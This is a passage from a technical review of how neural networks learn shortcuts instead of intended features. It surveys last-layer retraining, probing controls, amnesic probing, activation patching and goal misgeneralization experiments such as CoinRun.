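A network trained on digits whose colours did not predict the class reached 94.5%. The last two networks had the same worst-group accuracy as a network that contains no information about the digits, but training a new last layer recovered most of the achievable accuracy. Their representations were still worse, since they remained 14 to 17 points below 94.5%. It is uncertain how much of the 77.3% came from training, because there is no baseline from an untrained network.

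### Measuring the effect on the output

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained several networks on images that joined a digit to a CIFAR-10 picture, with the two halves perfectly correlated. The networks reached 100% accuracy. Randomising the digit scrambled their scores, while randomising the picture left the distribution of scores almost unchanged. One of the architectures, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the pictures alone, so the pictures were not too difficult to learn.

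Shah and colleagues changed the input and observed the output, so their test did not examine the inner layers. It is still stronger than a test of accuracy alone, because if the digit had merely outweighed the picture, the picture would still have shifted the scores.

The two studies' results are consistent for cars and trucks. The picture has almost no effect on the output, and a new last layer decodes it no better from this network than from one trained on digits alone. The simplest explanation is that the network never learned to tell cars from trucks. For the pair of digits, the intended feature can be decoded with 99% accuracy even though worst-group accuracy is zero. Those two figures aren't enough to determine whether the network ignores the lower digit or gives it less weight than the upper one.

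*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) gives a theoretical account of the extreme case, in which a two-layer network effectively loses all other features if simple ones are enough to classify the whole training set. Experiments with digits joined to CIFAR-10 pictures gave some support to this, including signs that training had removed features present in the random initial weights. That would match the suppression Hermann and Lampinen observed.

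An imperfect shortcut may only delay the learning of the intended feature. In *Complexity Matters* (2024), networks learned the intended feature more slowly when the correlation was stronger or the shortcut was simpler. They formed separate subnetworks for the two features and kept the shortcut after fully learning the intended one. Probe results may therefore depend on how long a network was trained. Kirichenko and colleagues trained their Dominoes networks for 500 passes through the data, which left plenty of time to learn a slow feature.

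### The contribution of pretraining

Retraining the last layer worked almost as well on a ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds as on one that had, so nearly all of the network's ability to recognize birds could have come from ImageNet. On CelebA, by contrast, training clearly improved the representation of hair colour.

Izmailov and colleagues found an even smaller effect on Waterbirds with ConvNeXt Large, a newer convolutional network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. It reached 94.0% before training on Waterbirds and 94.3% afterwards. The larger ImageNet has classes for many of the Waterbirds species. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main measure of how well a method learns features.

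Networks trained from random weights give a more direct answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared them with pretrained ResNet-50s:

| Worst-group accuracy | Standard training | After DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, pretrained | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| Waterbirds, random initial weights | 6.9% | 53.9% |
| CelebA, pretrained | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| CelebA, random initial weights | 39.8% | 85.0% |

Without pretraining, the new last layer was little better than chance on the worst group of Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues point to the small training set, which has 4,795 images compared with CelebA's 162,770, so the shortcut may not be the main obstacle on Waterbirds. The comparison does not include a network trained from scratch on equally few images with balanced backgrounds, which would separate the two causes.

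A large dataset is not always enough either. MultiNLI has about 206,000 training pairs of sentences, and a language model trained on it from random weights hardly learned the intended feature. Izmailov and colleagues fitted one new last layer to predict the relationship between the two sentences and another to predict whether the second contains a negation word. These are the worst-group accuracies:

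| Network | Relationship (intended) | Negation (shortcut) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, random initial weights | 45.4% | 94.9% |
| BERT-Base, pretrained but not trained on MultiNLI | 37.4% | 69.9% |
| BERT-Base, pretrained | 73.8% | 83.6% |
| BERT-Base, pretrained, weight penalty 3 | 66.0% | 94.4% |
| BERT-Base, pretrained, weight penalty 10 | 39.9% | 66.0% |
| DeBERTa-Large, pretrained | 84.8% | 68.3% |

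Guessing would give about 33% in the first column and 50% in the second. Neither pretraining alone nor training on MultiNLI alone produced a usable representation of the relationship. The two together did, and DeBERTa-Large, a stronger pretrained model, produced a better one. A moderately strong penalty on large weights made the shortcut easier to decode and the intended feature harder to decode. A penalty of 10 made both harder to decode.

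### Specialised training

Group DRO might be expected to teach a network more about the intended feature, but Izmailov and colleagues found little difference from standard training once they had retrained the last layers. They stopped Group DRO when worst-group accuracy on the validation set was highest:

| Worst-group accuracy | Standard, before | Standard, after DFR | Group DRO, before | Group DRO, after DFR |
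|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9% | 91.1% | 90.7% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 44.0% | 89.4% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.5% | 72.6% | 73.5% | 73.3% |
| CivilComments | 61.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 77.3% |

Group DRO mostly found better weights for the last layer, not a better representation. DFR helps little on MultiNLI, perhaps because BERT's representation lacks some of the information the task requires, as DeBERTa-Large's much higher score suggests. Group DRO's accuracy there is similar to DFR's, but since Group DRO doesn't improve the representation much either, this is no evidence that the representation contains all of that information.

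Longer training did not suppress the intended feature on these benchmarks. Five passes through the training data were enough to reach nearly the best accuracy after retraining, and further training left that accuracy roughly constant even where it harmed the original classifier. Standard training therefore does not inevitably cause the kind of suppression that Hermann and Lampinen found. Their networks started from random weights, and the second feature often added nothing to the first.

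Across 78 networks trained on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA, those with higher mean accuracy on ordinary data tended to have higher worst-group accuracy after retraining.

### Noise in the intended feature

In Waterbirds, the bird always determines the label, while the background predicts the wrong label 5% of the time. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022) studied the case where the intended feature is the less reliable one in *Freeze then Train*, for example because some images are mislabelled.

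They analysed a two-layer linear network that predicts a number. In training, the label equals the intended feature plus noise of variance η_c², and the shortcut equals the label plus noise of variance η_s². To minimise the squared error, the network should give the intended feature a weight of α and the shortcut a weight of 1 − α, where

α = η_s² / (η_c² + η_s²).

The noisier feature gets less weight. Now suppose this mixture is the only entry in the representation. On balanced data, the shortcut part of the entry is pure noise. A new last layer has to multiply the entry by 1/α to restore the intended feature to full strength, which leaves the shortcut's noise with a weight of (1 − α)/α = η_c²/η_s². The expected error is then

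1 + η_c²/η_s²

times the smallest possible error. If the shortcut's noise has four times the variance of the intended feature's, the error is only 25% above the minimum.

Ye and colleagues proved that the same factor limits the error of wider linear networks after long training, provided the intended feature is less noisy than the shortcut. When the intended feature is noisier, they proved a lower bound on the error that can be far above the minimum. These results assume unlimited training data.

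Ye and colleagues then tested the idea on real networks by changing some of the labels. All the networks started from ImageNet weights, so the effect of training on the new data is best measured by comparing the accuracy of last-layer retraining before and after it. On their version of Dominoes, the effect ranged from a gain of 6.7 points to a loss of 12, depending on which feature was noisier. On Waterbirds, training raised worst-group accuracy by 1.81 points with clean labels and lowered it by 5.5 points when the label didn't match the bird in 10% of images. It was already harmful at 6%, just above the 5% mismatch rate for the background. On CelebA, the gain fell from 2.5 points to 0.5.

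The losses on Waterbirds show that standard training can discard an intended feature that the network already had. Freezing part of the pretrained representation prevented most of this. With 10% noise, worst-group accuracy after retraining was 87.6% for ordinary training and 92.4% when Ye and colleagues froze a quarter of the features. Frozen features alone gave 93.1%.

Noise cannot explain every missing feature. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiment with binary digits, the network preferred the easy feature even though it was wrong 20% of the time and the hard feature only 10%. Ye and colleagues' theory does not account for the advantage a feature gains from being easier to compute, because both features in the theory are linear.

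### Mixed units in skin-lesion classifiers

A representation may also contain the intended feature in a form that is hard to separate from the shortcut. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, looked for this in photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions in their data had a coloured patch stuck to the skin nearby, and none of the malignant ones did. To obtain malignant images with patches for retraining and testing, they added patches to existing photographs. The accuracies of a pretrained ResNet-50 were:

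| Group | Standard training | After DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.29% | 77.72% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.77% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.38% | 85.84% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.00% | 98.61% |

DFR raised the accuracy of the worst group by more than 21 points, but much of this gain came from trading one kind of error for another. On images without patches, the average of the benign and malignant accuracies rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%. Only 12% of the training images were malignant, so fitting the last layer to equal numbers of each class would make the model predict "malignant" more often even without a shortcut.

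The patches also did not behave like the backgrounds in Waterbirds. The original network missed about the same share of malignant lesions with added patches as without, but it should have missed more of those with patches if it had treated them as a sign of a benign lesion. After DFR, accuracy in both classes was higher on lesions with patches than on those without. The new last layer may have learned to distinguish real patches, which appeared only with benign lesions, from added ones, which appeared only with malignant lesions.

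Le and colleagues also mapped where in the image individual units, the entries of the representation, responded. Some units responded to the patch or to irrelevant areas such as the image border, and DFR had set their weights to zero. Others responded to the lesion even when a patch was present. A third type responded to the lesion when there was no patch but to the patch when both were present, and DFR kept some of these units. On average, DFR set 96% of the weights to zero on the skin images and 65% on Waterbirds.

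A linear layer can sometimes cancel a shortcut by combining mixed entries. This is harder if a unit stops responding to the lesion when a patch appears, because the unit then carries no information about the lesion, though other units may. Le and colleagues showed examples of the three types but did not count them. They caution that the maps may be inaccurate and that the findings may not extend to other datasets.

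### Features lost before the last layer

The intended feature may be present in earlier layers but missing from the last one, as with some of the shape information in AlexNet and ResNet-50. In tests by Hameed and colleagues, giving the linear classifier features from all the layers of a ResNet-50 had mixed effects:

| Worst-group accuracy | Last layer only (DFR) | Features from all layers |
|---|---|---|
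| CelebA | 85.99% | 88.59% |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 67.31% | 69.69% |
| Waterbirds | 92.76% | 90.85% |

The gain on CelebA is larger than the variation between runs, but the gain on HAM10000 is not clearly larger. On Waterbirds, the extra features made results worse. Most of the selected features came from late layers. In these networks, information lost before the last layer seems to account for only a small part of the remaining errors.

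### Conditions and outcomes

The table puts the main conditions side by side. Percentages are worst-group accuracies after last-layer retraining.

| Condition | What happened to the intended feature | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut with 1% or 5% exceptions, random initial weights | Decodable almost as well as when trained alone | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| No exceptions, digit below digit | Decodable: 99%, against 92.5% for a network trained on the shortcut alone | Kirichenko and colleagues |
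| No exceptions, clothing below digit | Decodable, but no better than from a network trained on the shortcut alone | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| No exceptions, car or truck below digit | Poorly decodable, about the same as the 61.4% baseline | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| Two perfect predictors, one easier to decode before training | The harder one less decodable, sometimes below its untrained level | Hermann and Lampinen |
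| Hard feature more reliable than the easy one | Reliably decodable only when the network relied on it | Hermann and Lampinen |
| Small dataset, no pretraining (Waterbirds) | Barely decodable: 53.9%, against 92.9% with pretraining | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| Large dataset, no pretraining (CelebA) | Decodable: 85.0%, against 88.3% with pretraining | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| Large dataset, harder task, no pretraining (MultiNLI) | Poorly decodable: 45.4%, against 73.8% with pretraining | Izmailov and colleagues |
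| Intended feature noisier than the shortcut (Waterbirds) | Less decodable after training than before, by up to 5.5 points | Ye and colleagues |
| Units that respond to both lesion and patch | Decodable, but the new last layer retains some mixed units | Le and colleagues |

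## Testing whether decodable information is used

Last-layer retraining measures what a newly fitted classifier, or probe, can decode from a network. It doesn't show whether the original network uses that information. A probe may succeed because it has learned the task itself, or because it picks up information that has no effect on the output. It may also find little in activations that strongly affect the output. Many tests for telling these cases apart come from research on language models, where researchers often probe for grammatical properties such as parts of speech.

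### Controls on the probe

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, a language model that gives each word a vector and then adds information about the sentence in two further layers. A linear probe on the first of these layers predicted parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy. When the layers above the word vectors had random weights, accuracy was still 96.3%, so training those layers added less than one percentage point.

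Hewitt and Liang devised *control tasks* to measure how much the probe itself can memorise, which an untrained baseline doesn't show. They gave each distinct word a random tag, drawn at roughly the real tags' frequencies, and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

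| Probe and layer | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, untrained layers | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| Linear, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| 1,000 hidden units, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| 10 hidden units, first layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units was barely more accurate than the linear probe at predicting parts of speech, but it memorized most of the random tags, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. The probes on the second layer and the untrained network have similar accuracy but differ in selectivity. The probe on the second layer depends less on recognizing individual words.

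One problem with control tasks is that they are unlike real grammar. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in a control task. The best solution to a control task is to memorise the tag of every known word and guess the most frequent tag for the rest.

In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although a different test had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation contains no information about the random tags. A representation that identifies each word contains what a probe needs to look up that word's tag. Barez and colleagues therefore treat low selectivity as leaving the question open.

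A control is more informative if it tests the most likely alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether transplanting an activation from a language model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognizing the position alone. One control shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A similar control for Waterbirds would shuffle the bird labels among images with the same background, leaving the background as the only clue to the label.

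Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much a probe has to learn. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations xᵢ, but only Alice has the labels yᵢ and wants to send them in as few bits as possible. If both had a trained probe p, the labels would cost

−Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

bits. Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must include the cost of conveying it. In the *online code*, Alice sends a first block of t₁ labels without using a probe, which costs t₁ log₂ K bits if there are K possible labels. Alice and Bob then fit identical probes to the labels sent so far, use them to encode the next block, and continue until Bob has all the labels. If a few examples are enough to learn the task, the code is short.

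On ELMo's first layer, the online code took 96 kilobits for parts of speech and 515 for random tags, although the accuracies were fairly close (97.5% and 91.9%). On the word vectors alone, the probe was more accurate for random tags (96.3%) than for parts of speech (93.7%). This is reasonable because a word's vector is the same in every sentence, so the probe can use it to look up a random tag but not to tell whether "love" is a verb in a given sentence. The code was still much longer for random tags (302 kilobits) than for parts of speech (173).

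Code length also separated trained layers from random ones more clearly than accuracy did. For parts of speech in another ELMo model, accuracy was 97.8% for the trained layer and 95.7% for the random one, while the code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits. But the ranking can depend on the code. For identifying expressions that refer to the same thing, a code that directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights was slightly shorter for the random second layer than for the trained one, whereas the online code was shorter for the trained layer.

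### Properties that the task never needed

Controls on the probe can show that a property is easy to decode, but not that training on the task made it so. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by selecting MultiNLI sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense was the same in every example, so it could not help with the classification. They made similar datasets in which every subject, or every object, was singular.

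They trained networks on these datasets and then probed for the property that was constant in the training data. The table gives the probe accuracies for a recurrent network that averages its activations over the words of a sentence; guessing would give 50%.

| Training data and initial word vectors | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property constant, pretrained vectors | 82.8% | 78.8% | 75.5% |
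| Ordinary sample of equal size, pretrained vectors | 82.9% | 79.5% | 76.1% |
| Full dataset, pretrained vectors | 82.5% | 76.5% | 72.3% |
| Full dataset, random vectors | 61.4% | 67.7% | 63.9% |

Holding a property constant barely changed the probe's accuracy. Most of the information about tense came from the pretrained word vectors, as the drop in the last row shows. Similarly, a probe could decode the bird from a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, before any training on Waterbirds. Ravichander and colleagues also report that networks still encoded properties the task did not need when the word vectors were initialized randomly, and even when the property varied randomly with respect to the task.

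These experiments show that the task did not need the property, but they don't show that the network doesn't use it. A network trained only on past-tense sentences might still respond to tense when given a present-tense sentence. The datasets may also contain some sentences in the wrong tense, because the automatic rule for identifying tense agreed with the probing benchmark's labels in only 89% of cases.

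### Removing a direction

To test for use, a researcher can remove the information and watch the output. Let h be a representation and u the weights of a linear probe for the bird, scaled so that u has length 1. The intervention replaces h by

h′ = h − (u·h)u.

This sets the component of h along u to zero and leaves the perpendicular components unchanged. Other directions may still predict the bird, so *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP) fits a new probe to the altered representations, removes its direction too, and repeats until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

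If the next step is a linear last layer with weights w, the removal changes the score by −(u·h)(w·u). The size of this change depends on how far the representation extends along u and how much weight the last layer gives that direction. If w·u = 0, the removal doesn't change the score, even if a probe can decode the bird perfectly from that direction.

In the earlier example with two numbers, the representation is (c, s), where c stands for the bird and s for the background. The probe for the bird has weights (1, 0). The table gives the scores for a waterbird before and after removing this direction. The last column shows the result when the probe's weights are instead proportional to (1, 1), as they could be if it were fitted to images whose backgrounds usually match the bird.

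| Network and background | Before | After removing (1, 0) | After removing (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| c + 3s, water | +4 | +3 | 0 |
| c + 3s, land | −2 | −3 | −2 |
| c + 3s, neutral | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3s, water | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| 3s, land | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| 3s, neutral | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |

Labels don't show how much a classifier uses a feature. As noted earlier, deleting c from c + 3s changes no label on land or water backgrounds. The same is true of ac + 3s for any a between 0 and 3, although removing the bird changes the score by a. Accuracy on those images would therefore stay the same after the removal even if the bird had nearly as much weight as the background.

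Removing (1, 1) produces the opposite mistake. The score of a waterbird on water falls from +3 to 0 even in the network that ignores the bird, because this also removes part of the background information. The researcher would wrongly conclude that this network uses the bird. Balanced data therefore matter as much for choosing a direction to remove as for fitting a probe.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to remove grammatical properties from the representation that BERT passes to its word-prediction layer. In their first experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, and BERT was right about 94% of the time. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

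| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
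| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The results for parts of speech are good evidence that the model uses this information, because removing it lowered accuracy far more than removing random directions did. When Elazar and colleagues added the correct 45-type tags back and refitted the output layer, accuracy recovered to 92.7%.

The evidence is much weaker for dependencies, the grammatical links between words. Removing them took out 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and any removal on that scale destroys most of the representation. Supplying the correct dependencies brought accuracy back to only 73.8%, so the removal had also taken out other information. When Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the target words hidden, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 4.67% whether they removed dependencies or random directions.

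Phrase boundaries were decodable but apparently unused. The probes were right about 84% of the time, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common label, yet removing the boundary information didn't harm word prediction. It also hardly changed BERT's full set of word probabilities, no more than removing random directions did, so the boundaries were not simply outweighed by other information at this point in the network. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used them in earlier layers.

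Whether a model uses decodable information can also depend on the setting. With the target words hidden, removing information about where phrases start and end lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, respectively, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 points for removing random directions.

Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy doesn't predict a property's importance, and they report a rank correlation of 0.085 between the two. The correlation covers only six properties, so it is weak evidence about whether a general relationship exists. The phrase-boundary result is stronger evidence, because one clear case is enough to show that a decodable property can have no measurable effect.

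### Swapping activations in a network that counts

Removing information from a representation can produce one that the network would never compute. In *activation patching*, a researcher instead copies activations from one input into the network as it processes another. If this moves the output towards the network's output for the first input, the copied activations affect the output.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, tested this in a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and computes a vector, or *token*, for each. Tokens exchange information in each of the 12 layers. The classifier bases its answer on a separate token, called CLS, that gathers information from the patches. Huang and Chang trained the network to count between one and ten black shapes on a grid until it made no errors on test images.

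They then took an image with two shapes and a copy with one shape deleted, and swapped tokens between them. In the early layers, copying the deleted shape's token into the one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2. In the middle layers, copying the token of the shape that appeared in both images had the same effect. That token must therefore have carried information about the rest of the picture, yet linear probes recovered the count from such tokens only weakly.

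In the final layers, probes on these shape tokens were more than 90% accurate, but swapping the tokens had no effect. Probes on CLS were about as accurate in the middle layers, but swapping CLS changed the answer only in the final layers.

The network's design explains part of this mismatch. After the last exchange of information between tokens, only CLS can affect the answer, whatever a probe finds in the other tokens. In the middle layers, CLS is still receiving information from the shape tokens, which may override a copied value. The lack of effect there shows only that the count in CLS doesn't yet determine the answer, not that it is useless.

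A simple explanation for the success of the weakly decodable tokens is that the probe had to predict the exact count out of ten, whereas a swap only had to move the answer towards a neighbouring number. In an image reduced from three shapes to one, copying the remaining shape's token raised the answer to 2 but never to 3. A rough signal about the number of other shapes would be enough for this. Huang and Chang checked 20 pairs of images, all with the same network, so the pattern may not hold for networks trained on photographs.

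### Readable and used information in language models

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed the model to give the wrong answer, "True" or "False", to each of 1,600 factual statements. The probe separated true from false statements almost perfectly. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of the answers, so the direction affected the output.

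They then asked which components of the direction produced this effect. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses each activation as a sum of a few out of 16,384 learned features. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Removing sets of 16 features had these effects, averaged over five runs:

| Features removed | Answers changed |
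|---|---|
| High on both rankings | 12.1% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Most sensitive | 5.4% |
| Largest contribution to the probe's output | 17.6% |
| Random | 0.8% |

The fourth set was chosen by both how active each feature is and how closely it aligns with the probe. Its large effect shows that a probe can help find the features that matter, if the researcher doesn't rank them by the probe's weights alone.

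The differences are smaller in some checks. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on half the statements and tested them on the rest, features high on both rankings changed 12.2% of the answers, and an equal number that ranked high only for the probe changed 8.5%. The 16 features most aligned with the probe shifted the model's answer probabilities about half as much as those high on both rankings, so they do affect its output, even though they change fewer answers.

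Removing a feature for truth also didn't make the model more truthful. In a test on 800 statements, the removal changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. This evidence comes from one layer of one model.

Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, tested whether Llama-3.3-70B represents the expertise of the person it is talking to. They generated 28 research-planning dialogues between characters at four levels of expertise. A probe for the partner's expertise was most accurate at layer 8 of 80 (79%) and was close to chance (25%) by layer 40.

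For 48 pairs of dialogues, they added the difference between the two activations at a chosen layer. They measured the effect as

E = (p_patched − p_target) / (p_source − p_target),

where p is the probability that a probe at the last layer assigned to the source dialogue's level. The effect was 0.01 at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36, and above 0.90 from layer 40.

The small effect at layer 8 is more informative than the large effects in later layers. Adding the whole difference between two activations essentially turns one into the other, which changes everything that distinguishes the dialogues, not only expertise. Near the end of the network, this intervention would have an effect close to 1 for almost any property. The measure also relies on a late-layer probe, and probes hardly recovered expertise from the late layers.

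A check that didn't rely on a probe gave similar results. Changing the activation in late layers replaced about a third of the five most likely next words, while changing it at layer 8 replaced almost none. The activation at layer 8 therefore has little effect at the position tested, but it is less clear that the effects in late layers come from expertise.

Xun (2026), in *Located but Not Releasable*, studied a small transformer that tends to follow a misleading correlation even though a probe can decode the true causal relationship. In 48 eligible cases, transplanting activations at the evidence positions reproduced 89% of the change in behaviour caused by blanking out that evidence. This shows where the misleading evidence acts, but not that the network began to use the causal relationship.

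Xun also tried adding a single direction to the activations. This reduced the pull of the correlation from 0.382 to 0.311 at half strength and 0.264 at full strength, still well above the target of 0.08 that Xun had set in advance. A linear intervention can therefore change the output without reproducing the effect of a full swap. The model has 25.7 million parameters and the task is artificial, so these results are weak evidence about larger models.

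### The strength of a representation

Researchers often look first at the features that account for most of the variance in a representation. To test this approach, Lampinen trained a network to compute two features of a list of binary inputs through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network computed both perfectly on new examples, but the easy feature accounted for much more of the variance in its last hidden layer.

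A plot of the two directions with the most variance showed two clusters, determined entirely by the easy feature. When Lampinen kept only those two directions, the network's output was still perfectly accurate for the easy feature but fell to chance for the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature rose above chance only with at least four directions. A researcher who examined only the directions with the most variance would have missed that the network also computed the hard feature.

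Lampinen then moved the network's activations along a direction for each feature, computed as the difference between the average activations with the feature present and absent. Moving them along either feature's direction reversed the network's answers about that feature without affecting its answers about the other. Only an extremely large change along the hard feature's direction disrupted its answers about both. Reversing the answers about the hard feature took a smaller change because its representation was weaker.

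Suppose one output equals 5c and another equals s, where c is ±1 and s is ±5, so both outputs are +5 or −5. The entry s accounts for about 96% of the variance, but c matters just as much to the network's behaviour. Reversing an output's sign takes a change of just over 1 in c or just over 5 in s. The effect on the output is the size of the change multiplied by the weight that later layers give it, so neither factor is enough on its own. Tiwari and colleagues' ranking by the probe's weights left out how active the features were, while a ranking by variance leaves out the weights.

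Networks sometimes represent a harder feature most strongly. When Lampinen trained image networks to report colour, texture and shape together, ordinary convolutional networks represented colour most strongly, but ResNets favoured shape, even though shape took the longest to learn. This preference reversed in other tasks. Lampinen tested the features' causal role only in the network with binary inputs.

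How strongly a feature is represented can still affect what a new classifier learns. Lampinen trained new classifiers on a network's representations of an easy and a hard feature, which predicted the new label equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one, even though the two had played equal roles in the original network. This is consistent with classifiers favoring features represented at a larger scale.

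### What each test establishes

Even a clear effect doesn't identify what a component does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare this with experiments on zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region immediately disrupts the birds' song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The immediate effect includes disturbance to other regions that depend on the silenced one. The reverse can happen in neural networks, where later components may partly compensate for a removed component and hide the effect of removing it. Hu and colleagues also note that activation patching results can depend on which altered input is used and how the output is measured.

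| Test | What it establishes | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on new, balanced examples | A classifier of that kind can predict the property from the activations | Taking decodable information to be used |
| Untrained network | How much of the probe's accuracy needs no training | Leaving trained parts, such as word vectors, in the baseline |
| Control task with random labels | How much the probe can memorise from the representation | Taking low selectivity as proof that the property is absent |
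| Description length | How many examples, or how complex a probe, the task requires | Treating a short code as evidence of use |
| Training with the property held constant | The property can be decodable without having helped with the task | Taking "not needed" to mean "not used" |
| Removing directions | The output depends on the information removed | Removing correlated information too, or checking labels but not scores |
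| Swapping activations | The activations at that place and layer affect the output | Crediting one property with the effect of everything swapped |
| Share of variance | How strongly the representation varies with the property | Taking strength to be importance |

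## Studies of agents and language models

An agent, a system that chooses actions, can learn a shortcut instead of the goal its designers intended, much as a classifier can. If a coin always lies at the right-hand end of a game level during training, an agent earns the same reward whether it heads for the coin or for the right-hand end. Language models that answer questions can also contain information that their answers don't reflect.

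### Goal misgeneralization

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal, using two simpler terms:

- A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if developers can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with training a model from scratch. Tuning can mean changing the prompt or training on a small amount of data.
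- A model's behaviour is *consistent with a goal* in some setting if the model does the corresponding task well there without any tuning.

Goal misgeneralization occurs if, in the test setting, the model has the capabilities needed for the intended goal, but its behaviour fits some other goal and not the intended one. The definition doesn't require the model to represent either goal internally. Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional.

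By this standard, the Waterbirds networks were already capable of classifying birds before the repair, because fitting a new last layer worked far better than training a whole network from scratch on the same balanced images. Tuning an agent often changes all the weights, so if it succeeds quickly, that shows the network was close to a solution, but not that any layer already represented the intended goal.

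In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, a simple grid game, the agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses a point when a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which destroy monsters on contact. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, where monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. It often kept collecting shields after destroying all the monsters, so it gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes didn't have this problem.

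The first agent had eaten some apples in training and had never earned a point for a shield, so its training data contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart. Shah and colleagues didn't examine whether the network's activations also contained it.

The definition also covers systems that learn from a prompt. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of arithmetic dialogues. In each example, the model asked for the values of exactly two unknown variables before evaluating the expression. When the new expression was 6 + 2, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before answering 8. It could do the sum, but its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question first. This too is evidence about behaviour and capability, not about the model's activations.

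### CoinRun

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experimental demonstrations. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding some outcomes of its actions. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earns 10 points, and nothing else earns any. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them.

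During training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to a random place, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced these failures. Similarly, in the Dominoes experiments on images, a network could learn the intended feature when the shortcut failed in only 1% of cases.

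The agent may not have ignored the coin completely. An agent that couldn't see the coin would still sometimes run into it by accident. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often such an agent would miss the coin, and the agent trained with the coin always at the end missed it somewhat less often. If the difference isn't due to chance, seeing the coin affected the agent's actions, which would make the coin an outweighed feature. Langosco and colleagues did not probe the network for the coin, so whether it can be decoded is unknown.

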